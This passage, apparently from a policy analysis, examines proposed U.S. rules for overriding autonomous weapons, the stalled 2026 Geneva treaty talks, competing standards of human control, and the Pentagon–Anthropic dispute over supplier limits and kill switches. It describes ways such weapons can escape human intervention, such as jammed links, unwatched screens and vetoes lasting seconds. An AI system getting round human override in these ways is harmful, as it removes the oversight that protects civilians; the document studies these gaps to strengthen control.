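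| Proposed requirement | Link it would help | How a weapon could comply and still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision by human operators | Noticing the error | One person watches eight screens. |
| Adequate monitoring data | Noticing the error | The data come from the software that made the mistake. |
| A method of intervention or termination | Getting the command through, and compliance | The enemy jams the link. |
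| Fail-safe mechanisms for manual control | Compliance | The operator is kilometres away and out of contact. |
| Records of target selection data and logic | Foreseeing the next error | Investigators read the records after the attack. |
| A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Foreseeing the next error | Nobody recognises the near miss, so nobody reports it. |

The draft's effect depends on when the operator must be able to intervene. If the operator must be able to do so throughout the attack, the draft would rule out the Harpy and other weapons that fly without a communications link, which the directive allows after review. If a time limit set before launch counts as a method of termination, the draft would change much less. The second reading seems more likely, since the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

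The repository may be the most useful item on the list, because armies learn about rare errors mainly by collecting reports of them. An operator who stops a wrong attack just in time has found a fault that the next operator might miss, but at present other units could easily never hear about it. The committee would also put the Pentagon's independent testing office in charge of ensuring that weapons work as expected against a realistic enemy, though the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

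The draft would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. A president would have to make the final decision, but might choose from a list of options that an AI system had put together.

These rules are not binding unless they become law. The House Armed Services Committee released the final bill on December 8, as Smith reports in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The first two titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on procurement and research, include sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and standards for autonomous defences against small drones. No section heading in either title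 mentions human supervision, termination or an incident repository.

The headings of the first two titles, on procurement and research, are only weak evidence that negotiators dropped the Senate's rules. Congress put its provisions on autonomous weapons for fiscal 2025 and 2026 well after those titles, in sections 1066 and 1061.

### Geneva, November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block a decision. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026, without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to the legal news site Jurist.

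Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such an agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons.

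As a compromise, the conference told its group of governmental experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the decision as a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted.

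The conference therefore set no requirements for any of the steps needed to override an autonomous weapon. The experts still have to draft the substantive provisions, including any on human control or the ability to intervene.

Russia's argument has some force, because existing law already contains a duty to override. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military. But this duty applies only if someone is in a position to notice. If a drone sends back no video, as with the ten Ukrainian drones near Chasiv Yar, nobody may ever learn that the attack should stop. The protocol does not clearly require an army to keep a person watching, or to build a weapon that a person can call back. Most governments at the conference thought the law was not written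 with automated targeting in mind, and they seem to be right about that.

A treaty would be hard to verify. An inspector can see whether a drone has an antenna, but not whether its software waits for an operator's approval, and an army could change the software after the inspector left. The states that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did with cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States and Russia did not join that treaty and would probably not join this one.

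### Control, judgment or the loop

The Red Cross and many governments want rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The Cove reports that 42 states endorsed that standard in a joint statement in September 2025. NATO prefers "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility. Britain uses "appropriate human oversight" in one defence publication and "meaningful human control" in its wider doctrine, so the choice of words alone may not matter much.

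The case for requiring meaningful human control is that nobody can foresee everything before launch. A commander may judge well at noon and still need to stop the weapon at one o'clock because a ceasefire has begun or a family has driven into the area. The weakness of the standard is that states have not agreed on what makes control meaningful. A government could claim to have meaningful control because an operator has a veto, even if the operator has less than a second to use it.

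American officials put more weight on whether the weapon carries out its commander's intentions. This standard is closer to what commanders want, and it gives credit for setting careful limits, which can do more good than watching a missile defence system fire. But it sets no minimum for how much judgment is "appropriate". That could mean an hour of planning or a glance at a map, and the Pentagon decides what is enough.

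The American approach implies that a weapon can be permissible with humans out of the loop. CAPTOR is the best example, because there were no civilians in the deep water it searched and a stop button would have added little. The case for such a weapon is much weaker over a town. Some people also think a machine should never select a human being to kill, and better engineering or accuracy would not remove that objection. The Congressional Research Service notes that ethical concerns lie behind many of the calls for regulation or a ban.

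Some of the same examples suggest dropping "human in the loop" as a legal test. A commander who approves an AI agent's summary without seeing the evidence is in the loop but may have very little control, while a navy that lays mines like CAPTOR in the right place may have a good deal of control even though no one approves each attack. A better test would be how likely the weapon is to attack the wrong thing and whether anyone could prevent it.

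Requiring a person in the loop is a crude test, but it is easy to check because a log can show whether a person approved an attack. A test based on the weapon's reliability needs a limit on wrong attacks, which the directive does not set, and evidence that the weapon stays below that limit in war. If an army replaced the loop with a reliability test that lacked either, no weapon could clearly fail it.

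### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in early 2026 raised the question of whether a supplier may set its own limits on military use of its AI. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on February 27 and took what the association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

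Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) takes the decision as a sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The group campaigns against fully autonomous weapons, and the decision can also be read more narrowly, as a refusal to let a company decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Still, "any lawful use" is a loose limit because no American law bans these weapons. The main restrictions are in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

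The June memorandum went further and told agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House wants a supply chain that nobody can cut off during a war. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

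The contract limits that Anthropic wanted would have done little to control a weapon in flight. They apply earlier, when they keep a model out of a weapon that the model's maker thinks it cannot handle, so they help only with foreseeing errors. A supplier's off switch would be a real override, but a poor one, because the company would not know the commander's intent and the switch would add another key that an enemy could steal.

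A drawback of the ban on such switches is that a supplier may be the first to discover a fault in its model but can no longer withdraw the model from service by itself. If it finds that a new version does not respond to some stop commands, it has to persuade the government to act, and the units using the model need to hear about the fault before their next mission.
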